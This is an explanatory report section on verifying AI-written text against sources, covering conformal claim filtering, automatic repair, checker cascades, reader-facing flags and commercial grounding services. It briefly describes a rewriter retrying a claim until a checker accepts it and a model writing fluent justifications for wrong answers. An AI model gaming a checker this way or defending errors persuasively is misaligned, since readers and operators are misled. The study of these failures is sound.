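The small trained checker gave the library summary's four claims raw scores of 0.98, 0.71, 0.64 and 0.22. The summary's own threshold in step 2 is 0.71 on the strict reading (the reopening date's score) and 0.22 on the lenient one (the late-fee promise's score). If the 90th smallest threshold were 0.90, the system would publish the closing date and delete the other three claims.

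The method relies on the new response resembling the calibration responses. More exactly, the responses have to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of the 99 old ones and the new one is equally likely. The new response's own threshold is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it has a 90% chance of ranking 90th or lower. In those cases, the chosen threshold is high enough to remove every unsupported claim. In general:

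P(every claim left in a new response is supported) ≥ 1 − α

If no two thresholds are equal, the probability is also at most 1 − α + 1 ÷ (*n* + 1), so the filter is not much stricter than it needs to be.

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new responses. For any one set of 99, the long-run rate would usually fall between about 83% and 95%. The 90% is also an average over topics, and *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) warns that some groups may get weaker protection than the average suggests. If half the questions were about opening hours and half about fees, a filter could reach 90% overall with 97% on opening hours and 83% on fees. Calibrating each group separately fixes this, but every group then needs enough labels of its own.

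The labellers decide what counts as "supported", so the guarantee is no better than their labels. It also covers only the claims that the splitter found. If the system deletes claims from the original text, anything the splitter missed stays in. If a language model instead joins the surviving claims into a new paragraph, the guarantee doesn't cover anything that model adds.

### How much of the answer survives

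An empty response contains no unsupported claims, so it counts as a success. Mohri and Hashimoto reported that their method could reach 80% to 90% correctness while keeping most of the content of GPT-4's answers. Later tests with stricter targets have produced much worse results.

In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) filtered claims out of answers from systems that use the results of one search to write the next. They tested two generators on 60 questions from each of three datasets. Without filtering, 56% to 76% of answers were fully supported. With a 95% target, the figure rose to between 95.8% and 97.2%, but only 9.7% to 51.4% of answers had any claims left, and 4.4% to 31.1% of all claims were kept.

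In a follow-up, *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026), they used a newer generator, GPT-6 Luna, alongside Llama, and let the model decide when to search again. These are some of the results at the 95% target. Natural Questions contains real search queries, and TriviaQA contains trivia questions:

| Retrieval and generator | Questions | Answers not empty | Claims kept | Non-empty answers fully supported |
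|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop, GPT-4o-mini | Natural Questions | 9.7% | 4.4% | 72% |
| Multi-hop, GPT-4o-mini | TriviaQA | 48.4% | 31.1% | 95% |
| Multi-hop, Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 31.9% | 14.9% | 93% |
| Model-directed, GPT-6 Luna | Natural Questions | 17.2% | 10.7% | 89% |
| Model-directed, GPT-6 Luna | TriviaQA | 51.2% | 43.2% | 96% |

In the first row, nine in ten answers were empty, and more than a quarter of the rest still contained an unsupported claim. The system met its 95% target mainly by returning empty answers. At an 80% target, about 65% of answers had some content, and 70% of those were fully supported. Raising the target from 80% to 95% therefore removed most of the non-empty answers and hardly changed the reliability of those left.

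The score is a likely cause. Rehman and Yeh multiplied a passage's similarity to the search query by its similarity to the claim, which measures whether the claim is on topic. A claim that the library will reopen in September would score about as high as one giving the correct month. The small samples also made the filter harsh. With 30 calibration responses and a 95% target, step 3 gives position 30, the largest threshold, so one confident error in one response sets the threshold for every claim. In both studies, the model that wrote the answers also labelled their claims, so the support rates may be too high.

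An operator should therefore report any conformal guarantee together with the share of answers that are non-empty and the error rate among them. To avoid the problem, *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) proposes calibrating how the generator samples its answers so that it produces more useful ones. This requires control over the generator, which a separate check does not need.

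### When new responses differ from the calibration set

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested conformal filtering on biographies, mathematics problems and search questions in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*. They gave the generator enough reference text to answer, so an empty answer was a failure. Many answers were still empty under strict factuality targets.

They then broke the assumption of exchangeability in two ways. In one test, they calibrated the filter on 50 examples written by GPT-4 and applied it to text from smaller open models. The share of responses with no unsupported claims often fell below the target, especially on mathematics. Some entailment scorers met the target with one generator by deleting far more correct claims, but missed it with another. An operator who changes the generator or the splitter therefore needs a new calibration set.

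In the other test, they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the correct claims with plausible false ones written by a language model, keeping only those that the model accepted as something it might have written. The success rate dropped sharply as the share of false claims grew. Adding the same proportion of false claims to the calibration set brought the rate back to the target, but many more answers became empty. Adding too few left the rate below the target. Nobody knows the right proportion in advance, and an attacker who plants false claims can change it at any time.

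The scorer doesn't need to be large. On the biographies, a 184-million-parameter entailment model that compared each claim with the whole reference did as well as or better than LLM scorers. Among the LLM scorers, a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters did as well as one with 32 billion. Chen, Chen and colleagues report that the entailment model needs over 100 times less computation than gpt-oss-20b, but their own estimates for a single pass give a factor of about 29. The larger figure may assume that the LLM scores each claim several times, as it did in many of their experiments. LLM scorers kept more correct claims on mathematics, where checking a claim often takes several steps.

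### Rewriting the claim

Rewriting can save the correct part of a claim, but the language model may introduce a new error. GenAudit, an early system from Krishna, Wallace and colleagues (2024), leaves the final decision to the user. Its model was trained on Wikipedia summaries that people had corrected. For each sentence, the model lists the supporting source sentences and proposes a revision, and the user accepts or rejects each edit. In one training example, a sentence names two of an actor's films, but the article gives a different year for one and doesn't mention the other. The correct revision keeps the title of the film in the article and removes the year and the other film.

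Annotators reviewed GenAudit's edits to summaries from eight models. About 95% of the words it marked for removal or replacement were wrong, but it found only 40% of the wrong words. The annotators accepted 78% of its replacements. GPT-4, prompted to do the same job, found about as many errors, but only 28.5% of the words it marked were wrong, and its edits made the text 8.8% longer. When Krishna and colleagues set GenAudit to find 60% of the wrong words, only 40% of the words it marked were wrong. These models are old, but an operator should still measure how much correct text an editor changes.

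Mulakkayala and colleagues compared automatic repairs made without human approval. A detector had flagged 916 of RAGTruth's 2,700 test responses. The system split these into claims and scored each claim against the source. If a claim scored below 0.50, the system deleted it, replaced it with the most similar piece of source text, or had a 7-billion-parameter model rewrite it. Before accepting new text, the system checked it for numbers, dates and names that weren't in the source and scored it again. If a rewrite failed these checks, the system tried source text, and if that failed too, it deleted the claim.

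Three language models then judged whether each repaired answer still contained anything unsupported:

| | Untouched | Delete | Replace with source text | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims kept, some in changed form | 100% | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |
| Judged faulty by Qwen | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Judged faulty by Llama | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Judged faulty by Gemma | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

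All three judges ranked the methods the same way, with deletion removing the most errors and rewriting the fewest. But they were unreliable on the absolute level of error. Qwen recognised only 26% of the answers that annotators had marked as clean, and Gemma only 2%.

One claim was that a woman had been arrested on 26 March and could face 15 years in prison. The source supported the prison term but not the date. Deleting the claim lost both details, while rewriting it removed only the date. In another case, the system replaced a claim about a restaurant's classy atmosphere with a complaint about its menu from the source. The study's measures count that as content kept, although the original point is gone.

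Repair almost certainly deleted correct content. At a threshold of 0.50, only 40% of the claims the scoring model flagged overlapped with an error the annotators had marked. The system edited 83.5% of the 176 flagged answers in which the annotators found no errors. Deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each edited answer. Some of these edits may have removed errors the annotators missed, but the judges weren't reliable enough to determine how many.

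It is harder to tell whether rewriting added new errors, because Mulakkayala and colleagues didn't count new errors separately from old ones that survived. The acceptance check gives some indication, since it rejected 773 of the model's 1,686 proposed rewrites (46%). Some of the rejected rewrites were probably fine, but publishing every rewrite without checking it would be a considerable risk.

A rewriter is more likely to help if it has information that the original writer lacked or overlooked. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* cites tests on reasoning tasks in which models that tried again without outside feedback sometimes kept their errors or added new ones. By contrast, in *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026), a second model rewrote replies using the full record of the work they described, which reduced the average number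 of errors per reply from 0.73 to 0.54 and also reduced omissions. The rewrites could still have added some new errors, since the averages show only the net change.

Rewriting a claim until a checker accepts it can let an unsupported claim through. If a checker wrongly accepts 20% of unsupported claims and its mistakes are independent, it will accept at least one of five unsupported attempts 67% of the time. It is safer to delete the claim after one or two failed attempts, and a different checker should assess the final version.

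### Sending doubtful cases to another checker

Escalation uses more computation only when the first verdict is uncertain. In a comparison of decision models, Liu, Xue and colleagues tested a confidence cascade, in which one model settles the cases where its confidence is high and passes the least confident ones to the next. Most cascades go from a model that needs little computation to one that needs more. Theirs started with the most accurate model and used less accurate ones for a second opinion, which can work if different cases are difficult for different models.

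The best cascade for checking against a source had pplx pass 20% of RAGTruth responses to jev. Its balanced accuracy was 84.6%, 1.9 points above gpt-6-sol and 2.0 above pplx alone. It cost 1.25% as much as gpt-6-sol and took 0.4 seconds per response instead of 2. Cascades also matched or beat gpt-6-sol on the two kinds of factual error, and across all three tasks they cost between 1% and about 3% as much.

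The 84.6% comes from the best of 36 settings, which Liu, Xue and colleagues chose using the same responses they tested it on. When they chose the settings on four fifths of the data and tested on the rest, the figure was 84.2%. The cascade still beat pplx alone, but its lead over gpt-6-sol was no longer statistically significant. Its cost advantage barely changed, so the cascade is attractive even if it only matches gpt-6-sol.

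On logical contradictions, every cascade that sent any cases to a second model was less accurate than pplx alone, which was 3.9 points behind gpt-6-sol. The decision models shared many of their errors on that task, so a second opinion often repeated the mistake or replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one. Even on RAGTruth, accuracy fell when pplx sent too many cases to a second model. Because more second opinions can lower accuracy, operators should use their own labels to test what share of cases to send.

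A cascade also can't correct errors that the first model makes confidently, because those claims never reach the second model. When a missed error could do serious harm, some claims that the first model confidently accepts should also go to a second checker, such as all those that involve a dose or a deadline.

### Sending claims to people

People can settle questions that a second model can't, such as whether "will reopen" is an acceptable summary of "is expected to reopen". They are also the most expensive option. Seo and colleagues needed four minutes for each benchmark example. At that rate per response, reviewing pplx's 97 flags per 1,000 responses would take about six and a half hours, and reviewing gpt-6-sol's 353 would take more than 23.

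Reviewers miss errors too. Krishna and colleagues gave four people, the best of 23 candidates, three minutes to find errors that a language model had inserted into news summaries. The reviewers found 62% of the wrong words on their own and 79% when GenAudit showed them its evidence and suggested edits.

If the council's reviewers catch only 80% of the unsupported claims they check and never reject a supported one, reviewing a claim costs £2.50 plus 0.2 × p × £20, where p is the chance of an error. Reviewing the reopening date then costs £3.94, compared with £3.20 for deleting it, and reviewing the county's share costs £4.10, compared with £3.00. Review is now the cheapest option only when p is between about 16% and 28%, and none of the four library claims falls in that range. Real reviewers may do better than this, because judging one flagged claim with the relevant passage on screen is easier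 than searching a whole summary under time pressure, but an operator should measure their accuracy before relying on it.

Reviewers with limited time should start with the claims where a check saves the most money, which aren't always the ones with the lowest scores. Deleting the late-fee claim costs £1.80 and even a perfect review costs £2.50, so reviewing it saves nothing. The claim about the county's share has a higher score, but a perfect review of it costs 50p less than deletion. If no reviewer is available, the operator has to either delete such claims or publish them with a mark, and the better choice depends partly on how readers respond to marks.

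## Showing flags and scores to readers

A mark on a published claim is worthwhile only if readers judge the text better with it than without it. Most studies of marks measure something easier, so it helps to keep four outcomes apart:

- Preference: which display people like.
- Trust: how reliable they think the system or its text is.
- Checking behaviour: whether they open the source, and how long they spend on it.
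- Correct judgement: whether they accept supported claims and reject unsupported ones.

Readers might say they prefer and trust a library summary with a green tick beside every sentence, but the ticks would also make borrowers more likely to believe its promise of no late fees.

### Colouring the text

*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, each with 104 IBM employees. Participants saw a question, an answer and a source text that they had to treat as accurate. The first experiment used a question about Beyoncé's films, and about half of the answer was wrong. The second used either a medical or a human resources question.

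After rating the plain answer, participants rated six marked-up versions. One style coloured everything on a scale from red to green, another coloured only the parts with low scores, and another added numbers to coloured underlines. Each style came in a version for whole phrases and a version for single terms. These are some of the average ratings, out of 7:

| Display | Trust, first experiment | Trust, second | Ease of checking, first | Ease of checking, second |
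|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 2.63 | 2.75 | 4.29 | 4.81 |
| Every phrase coloured | 3.31 | 3.67 | 4.74 | 5.03 |
| Only doubtful phrases coloured | 3.22 | 3.38 | 4.53 | 4.58 |
| Numbers on phrases | 3.21 | 3.55 | 4.38 | 4.51 |
| Numbers on single terms | 3.54 | 2.94 | 4.32 | 3.57 |

Participants liked coloured phrases best. When they ranked all seven versions in the second experiment, the version with every phrase coloured had an average rank of 2.6, compared with 5.1 for plain text. All three phrase displays also raised trust in both experiments. The displays helped less with checking. Colouring every phrase made checking slightly easier than with plain text in the first experiment, but no display made it significantly easier in the second, and numbers on single terms made it clearly harder.

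People trusted the system more after seeing half of its answer in red, perhaps because they gave it credit for the warnings, which would be reasonable if the warnings were accurate. Do and colleagues argue that the marks moved trust in the right direction for everyone: people who had thought the plain answer accurate trusted the system less afterwards, and people who had noticed its errors trusted it more. But only 17 participants in the first experiment and 13 in the second had thought the answer accurate. Their trust might also have fallen without the marks, because people who give an unusually high rating tend to give a lower one next time.

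Participants in these experiments did not have to find errors. The scores were also nearly ideal, because the researchers either wrote them by hand or calculated them by comparing the faulty answer with a correct one, whereas a real checker would have coloured some errors green.

### Marking doubtful content or hiding it

Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, did test judgement. They assigned 148 IBM employees to one of five displays and asked them to imagine being journalists. Each participant read four ChatGPT biographies from the FActScore data, in which about 43% of the facts were wrong, and after each one judged whether a statement about the person was correct. A link to Wikipedia was available throughout. The marks followed the human labels in the dataset, so the display behaved like one with a perfect checker:

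| Display | Trust, out of 5 | Correct judgements | Opened the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.22 | 78% | 58% |
| Wrong parts highlighted | 3.23 | 66% | 37% |
| Correct parts highlighted | 3.31 | 78% | 60% |
| Wrong parts removed | 3.87 | 86% | 59% |
| Wrong parts made vague | 3.87 | 90% | 56% |

Removing the wrong parts or making them vague ("moving to another country in the 1950s" instead of "moving to Paris in 1950") led to higher trust than any of the other three displays. The only significant differences in correct judgements were between these two displays and the one that highlighted the wrong parts. The differences in link use could all be due to chance.

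The 66% score is the most worrying result in the table. Anyone who rejected every highlighted statement and accepted the rest would have scored 100%, so many participants must have ignored or misunderstood the highlights. Some may have thought the orange highlighting meant emphasis, since people usually highlight what matters. An operator who adds marks should at least test whether readers understand them.

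Hiding wrong facts had a built-in advantage in this test because readers could score 100% by accepting only the statements that appeared in the biography. A real checker also deletes correct claims, which readers using this strategy would reject. Readers may also not notice how much is missing. They did not rate biographies as significantly less complete when the wrong facts were removed, even though "[..]" marked each deletion.

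The extra trust was justified here because all the remaining text was correct. It would be less justified after the automatic deletions described in the previous section, which left many errors in place.

### Whether marks lead people to check

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, logged what 26 creative professionals did as they developed climate stories with an AI assistant that quoted from 162 documents. Each person did one 20-minute task with plain quotes and numbered citations, and another with coloured underlines that showed how closely each quote matched its source. Green meant a score of 0.8 or more, yellow 0.4 to 0.8, and red below 0.4. Clicking an underlined quote opened the document at that passage.

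| Average per person | Plain quotes | Coloured quotes | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, out of 7 | 4.58 | 5.11 | Yes |
| Hovers over citations | 3.5 | 21.4 | Yes |
| Sources opened | 1.8 | 2.6 | No (p = 0.26) |
| Source visits under 30 seconds | 0.35 | 1.31 | Yes |
| Ease of checking, out of 7 | 5.19 | 5.38 | No |

The paper's abstract lists more source views among the results, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Hovers rose sixfold, but 95% of the hovers in the coloured version were over underlines that the plain version didn't have. The safest interpretation is that people glanced at sources more often. The clickable quotes may have contributed as much to this as the colours, since the study introduced both together.

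The colours directed attention to doubtful quotes. Yellow and red underlines received 3.2 hovers each, compared with 0.9 for green ones. Xu, Zhao and colleagues later reviewed all 84 yellow and red quotes and found that 79 were wrong (a precision of 94%), mostly because they were fabricated or attributed to the wrong source. They report no review of the 1,256 green quotes, so the miss rate is unknown, and they did not measure whether participants noticed the errors.

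Trust fell in *PaperTrail*, an experiment with 26 NASA researchers by Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026). Participants edited two drafts about Mars exploration, which a language model had written at about 300 words, and could question a chatbot about four papers on the subject. In one task, the chatbot's answers had ordinary source citations. In the other, the interface split each answer into claims, matched them with evidence, and showed which claims lacked support and which claims from the papers the answer had left out.

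With the detailed display, trust in the model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 out of 7. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance by how little of the draft people changed:

reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced ÷ length of the longer version)

This score was 0.73 with ordinary citations and 0.75 with the detailed display, not a significant difference. Participants also found the detailed display harder to use. More than half mentioned lack of time, and one wrote that they had depended on the AI more because of it. Several complained that the system was slow.

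This is decent evidence that people can become more sceptical without acting on it. But the support marks were on the chatbot's answers, while the reliance score came from edits to a separate draft. The score also doesn't distinguish good edits from bad ones, and leaving a correct sentence alone is the right decision.

The trust results may differ partly because the studies asked different questions. Do and colleagues asked how much people trusted the system "with the information presented in this way", so a helpful display could raise the rating. Martin-Boyle and colleagues told participants to rate the language model and ignore the rest of the interface. The mix of marks probably matters too, because 94% of the underlines in the storytelling study were green. An operator can't tell from a trust rating alone whether a display is working.

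Readers' confidence can rise without their accuracy improving. In *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 18 people checked summaries of 60-document collections. Every version of the interface showed the same verdicts and highlighted evidence but arranged the documents differently. Arranging them by topic or by their relation to the summary, instead of in a list, raised the average score on ten tasks from 6.3 to 8.6. Nearly all of the gain came from tasks about which topics and documents were relevant. The arrangement had no significant overall effect on finding contradicted or unsupported claims. When participants had to select the documents behind a verdict, one arrangement made them more confident but no more accurate.

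### Source, passages or explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of judgement. They showed 162 members of the US public answers that a language model had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Each article had five answers, covering details such as where the research took place and what it found. On average, 30% of the answers shown were wrong. The researchers had created the wrong answers by asking the model for plausible but incorrect ones, so a study in Scotland might be placed in Alberta.

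Participants decided whether each answer was correct. Each of three groups, with 54 people in each, had one kind of help:

- Article: the full text as a PDF, with a search function.
- Passages: the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the answer.
- Explanation: a language model's account of why the answer fitted the article.

Irons and colleagues report how often each group was right and how often it accepted an answer. From these, it is possible to work out how many wrong answers each group accepted. If c is the share of correct answers accepted and w the share of wrong answers accepted, then

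acceptance = 0.7c + 0.3w

accuracy = 0.7c + 0.3(1 − w)

Subtracting one from the other gives w = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) ÷ 0.6. For the explanation group, that is (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) ÷ 0.6, or about 0.60. The two calculated rows below are approximate:

| | Article | Passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
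| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Correct answers rejected (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the answers, out of 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Trust in the help, out of 7 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the groups made very different mistakes. People with explanations accepted three in five wrong answers and rejected almost no correct ones. People with passages caught the most errors, in less time than people with the article, but they also rejected about one correct answer in six. Some of those rejections may have happened because the three paragraphs left out information needed to confirm the answer.

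Overall accuracy would be even more misleading if errors were rarer. If only 10% of answers were wrong and people behaved the same way, the explanation group would be right about 92% of the time, compared with 89% with the article and 84% with passages, but would still accept six in ten errors. An operator who tracked only accuracy would therefore choose to show explanations, even though readers who saw them accepted the most errors.

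To get the explanations, the researchers prompted the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", but they told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct. The model still explained why some wrong answers were wrong, and the researchers kept those explanations. The 60% therefore applies to a model told to defend every answer. A checker told to look for errors would defend fewer answers, and readers would probably accept fewer.

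The study is still relevant to a neutral checker, because every checker misses some errors. If an LLM judge wrongly passes a claim and writes a fluent reason, readers see much the same thing as the explanation group did, and the reason makes the mistake more persuasive. For the library summary, the reason might be "Supported. The notice extends loans during the closure, so borrowers will not be charged."

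Participants trusted the answers more when given explanations, although they did not trust the explanations more than the other kinds of help. People who trusted the answers more also accepted more of them (a correlation of 0.57). Asking readers whether they trust the checker would therefore have missed the problem.

The type of answer mattered too. For short facts such as a location, the kind of help made no significant difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, people given the article were more accurate than people given explanations. Irons and colleagues treat this finding as preliminary, but summaries are the kind of text that a check like this has to handle.

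One study suggests that passages and explanations affect readers differently because a passage gives them information and leaves the decision to them, while an explanation also recommends a decision. One possible remedy is to have the model give the case for and against each claim. The study cites earlier work in which this showed promise, though it may not remove the problem. The participants were members of the public with little at stake, and professional reviewers might examine an explanation more critically.

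### Influence that readers don't notice

People can be sceptical of a text and still be influenced by it. *First Impressions* (2026) studied AI summaries shown alongside user reviews. Participants said they relied more on the reviews, and they sided with the reviews when the two conflicted. Yet the AI summary was the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked it as such, and it often influenced people who had marked it as unhelpful. Confidence scores and disclaimers are supposed to make readers more sceptical, so they would do little for these readers, who already distrusted the summary.

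Another problem with marking a claim after someone has read it is that they may already remember the claim. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect. *The history of an idea*, by Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, describes how people who encounter misleading information after an event often later report it as their own memory of the event.

In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident and return to the subject 24 hours later. Errors in an AI-generated police report distorted both their memory of the incident and their perceptions of it. The study also tested two safeguards, including having people actively review the report, but both gave only partial protection.

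Misleading conversations with a chatbot may create more false memories than misleading summaries do. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), 200 people watched a video of a crime and then answered questions about it, five of them misleading. Those questioned by a generative chatbot formed over three times as many false memories immediately afterwards as the control group. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, people read an article and then either read an AI summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. Misleading summaries caused a slight increase in false memories that was not statistically significant, while misleading conversations had a larger effect.

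None of these experiments tested marks on individual claims, and the results for summaries are mixed, but they are still a good reason to finish the check before the text appears. If the library summary appears at once and the flag on late fees arrives ten seconds later, a quick reader will already have read the promise and may have closed the page. If an error is found after publication, editing the page without telling anyone doesn't help people who have already read it. The council would have to contact them, and the message should both withdraw the wrong claim and give the right information ("late fees still apply after 30 June", if that is the policy). Even then, some readers will probably remember the original claim.

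### Marking up the library summary

The small trained checker gave the four claims raw scores of 0.98, 0.71, 0.64 and 0.22. The 100 labelled claims justified only two bands: 85% of claims scoring 0.8 or above were supported, and 48% of those below. One display would put a band on every claim:

> The Mill Road library closes on 3 March for repairs (*usually supported*) and will reopen in June (*check this*). The county is paying £120,000 (*check this*), and borrowers will not pay late fees (*check this*).

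Another would mark only the claims that score below 0.5, and add the nearest passage from the notice:

> The Mill Road library closes on 3 March for repairs and will reopen in June. The county is paying £120,000, and borrowers will not be charged late fees (*not found in the notice; nearest passage: "Loans due during the closure are extended to 30 June"*).

The first version marks both unsupported claims, but it also marks the county's share, which is correct. It doesn't show that the late-fee promise is much more doubtful than the other two marked claims. A reader who checks the county's share first and finds nothing wrong may not check the rest.

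The second version is easier to read, and a reader can check the marked claim without leaving the page. But the reopening date now looks as certain as the closing date. Someone planning a June wedding in the library's hall would have no hint that, according to the notice, the building is only expected to reopen by then.

A better display would mark only the doubtful claims but let readers open the matching passage for any claim. The passage for the reopening date contains the words "is expected to reopen", and the passage for the county's share contains the two numbers needed to calculate it. This design fits the results of Irons and colleagues, whose participants caught the most errors when they were shown passages. The passage should appear without a verdict such as "confirmed", because a relevant passage can still fail to support the claim.

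Whether to mark everything depends partly on length. People preferred to see every phrase coloured, but the answers they saw were short. In the second experiment by Do and colleagues, the human resources answer had 39 marked terms, and one participant complained that numbers in coloured bubbles made the text hard to read. A typical AI Overview has about 13 claims, of which one or two are unsupported. Marking all 13 would draw a lot of attention to the supported claims, which don't need it.

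Bands are safer than numbers. Few operators have enough labels to tell 0.71 from 0.64, and readers in the second experiment found numbers harder to use than colours. Readers can also misinterpret numbers. One participant in the storytelling study reported more trust on seeing a confidence score of 100%, but that score only meant that the quoted words were in the document. The document could still be wrong or out of date, as other participants complained.

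The label on a band should therefore name the evidence, as in "matches the council notice", because "verified" or "correct" would overstate the result of the check. The label should also work without colour, since Do and colleagues acknowledge that their red-to-green scale is a poor choice for colour-blind readers.

Readers also need to know what an unmarked sentence means. It may have passed the check with a high score, barely cleared the threshold, or never been checked. Readers can't tell these cases apart and will probably take them all as approval. The display should have a separate label for "not checked", and a line near the text can explain that unmarked claims may still be wrong. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which simple disclaimers that stayed on screen were effective, so this line may be worth including, though the results of *First Impressions* suggest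 it won't be enough.

### Whether to show marks at all

The best argument for showing marks is that without them, readers don't know where to look. In the GenAudit study described earlier, reviewers found 62% of the wrong words on their own and 79% with the tool's evidence and suggested edits. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite another laboratory study in which highlighting doubtful text helped people catch errors, and one in which links to sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers. Marking a claim also keeps information that deleting it would remove. A false alarm on the county's share wastes a few seconds of a reader's time if the claim stays on the page, but deleting the claim leaves the reader with nothing to check.

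The argument against showing marks is that they can create trust the system hasn't earned. Trust rose in both experiments by Do and colleagues and in the storytelling study, but none showed that people got better at finding errors. When Do and Geyer measured judgement, perfectly accurate highlights didn't improve it compared with plain text. A real checker would leave some errors unmarked, and readers who rely on the marks may stop looking for those errors.

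A simple calculation shows when this loss outweighs the gain. Let m be the checker's miss rate, a the share of marked errors that readers recognise, and u the share of unmarked errors that they find for themselves. Then

errors found = (1 − m)a + mu

Suppose readers find 60% of the errors in plain text. When a checker marks errors, they recognise 90% of the marked ones but find only 40% of the unmarked ones, because they are paying less attention. If the checker misses 32% of errors, readers find about 74% of the total (0.68 × 0.9 + 0.32 × 0.4). If it misses 60%, they still find only 60%, and the marks have just made them more trusting. The 90% and 40% figures are invented, and an operator has to measure them for a particular display and audience.

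The operator can measure them by giving one group of readers plain text and another group marked text, with known errors in both. The marks should come from the real checker, including its false alarms and misses, because u can't be measured with perfect marks. Readers should say which claims they accept, and the operator should count wrong claims accepted and correct claims rejected separately. Detecting a rise in the share of errors found from 60% to 74% takes about 170 judgements of wrong claims in each group, or roughly 30 readers judging six wrong claims each. More readers would be safer, because judgements by the same person tend to be alike.

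Current evidence supports showing passages more than showing scores. An operator who can't run such a test should start with passages, add marks only for claims the checker clearly rejects, and avoid marking the rest as approved.

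## Running the check in a live system

An operator who doesn't want to host a checker can use a paid service from Google, Microsoft or Amazon that compares a text with supplied evidence. These companies' documentation uses "grounded" where this report usually uses "supported".

### What the commercial services return

Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service that accepts an answer and up to 200 pieces of evidence, each up to 10,000 characters long. The service treats each sentence as one claim, which passes only if the evidence supports all of it. For each sentence, it returns citations to the supporting passages and, on request, a score from 0 to 1. A citation threshold, 0.6 by default, controls how strong the support must be. The service also labels sentences such as "Here is what I found" as not needing a check, which distinguishes them from sentences that passed.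 Google says the service responds in under 500 milliseconds, which is fast enough to check every chatbot answer.

The service also gives the whole answer a support score, which is roughly the share of its claims that the evidence supports. In one of Google's examples, the first sentence correctly names the director of *Titanic*, and the second names its stars as Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet. The second sentence fails, although Winslet was in the film, and the answer scores 0.54. That means about half the sentences are supported, not that the answer has a 54% chance of being right. Like any average, the score can hide one unsupported sentence in a long answer, so an operator should act on the sentence scores rather than the overall score.

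Both sentences of the library summary mix supported and unsupported claims, so on the strict reading even a perfect checker would score the summary near 0. The operator can avoid this by submitting each claim as a separate sentence.

Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* offers a fast mode that gives a yes-or-no result and a slower mode that explains each flagged segment. Microsoft recommends the fast mode for live use and the slower one for development and debugging. The service works best in English. According to Microsoft's *Quickstart*, the output includes the unsupported words and an "ungrounded percentage", the proportion of the text that is unsupported, not a probability. In 2024, Microsoft described the underlying checker as an entailment model.

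Microsoft also offers automatic correction, still in preview. *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations* (katelynrothney, 2024), a post on a Microsoft blog, explains that a flagged sentence triggers a new request to the generator. Before the user sees the sentence, the system may delete it if it is unrelated to the evidence, and otherwise the generator rewrites it. In one example from Microsoft's documentation, the answer gives an interest rate of 5%, but the source gives 4.5% "as of July 2024". The corrected text is "The interest rate is 4.5%." This matches the source's number but omits the date, so a reader two years later could mistake an old rate for the current one.

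The check from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, instead gives the whole response one score for grounding and another for relevance to the question (*Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*). The operator sets a minimum for each score, and the service either blocks a response that scores too low or only reports the result. A low score doesn't show which claim failed, so blocking the library summary because of its claim about late fees would also remove the closing date.

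The service has two tiers. The Classic tier lowers the score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences, so the county's £120,000 would probably lower the summary's score. The Standard tier handles reasoning better, but the operator has to let AWS process requests in other regions, which may rule it out for private documents. If an operator updates the configuration and leaves out the tier, the service goes back to Classic. By default, the service doesn't apply its other filters, including the one for prompt attacks, to text marked as evidence. An operator who wants those filters to scan retrieved pages for planted instructions has to mark the pages both as evidence and as text to filter.

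Operators who build their own check can use ready-made components. OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection*, for example, has a language model compare text with the operator's stored documents. Its confidence score runs in the opposite direction from Google's and Amazon's, because it measures confidence in the flag:

| Number | What it describes | A high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Google's support score | Roughly the share of claims supported | More support |
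| Google's claim score | How well the evidence supports one sentence | More support |
| Microsoft's ungrounded percentage | The share of the text that is unsupported | Less support |
| Amazon's grounding score | How well the source supports the whole response | More support |
| OpenAI's confidence | How sure the model is that the text has an unsupported claim | Less support |

An operator who switches providers therefore can't keep the old threshold. The documentation doesn't present any of these numbers as a calibrated probability either.

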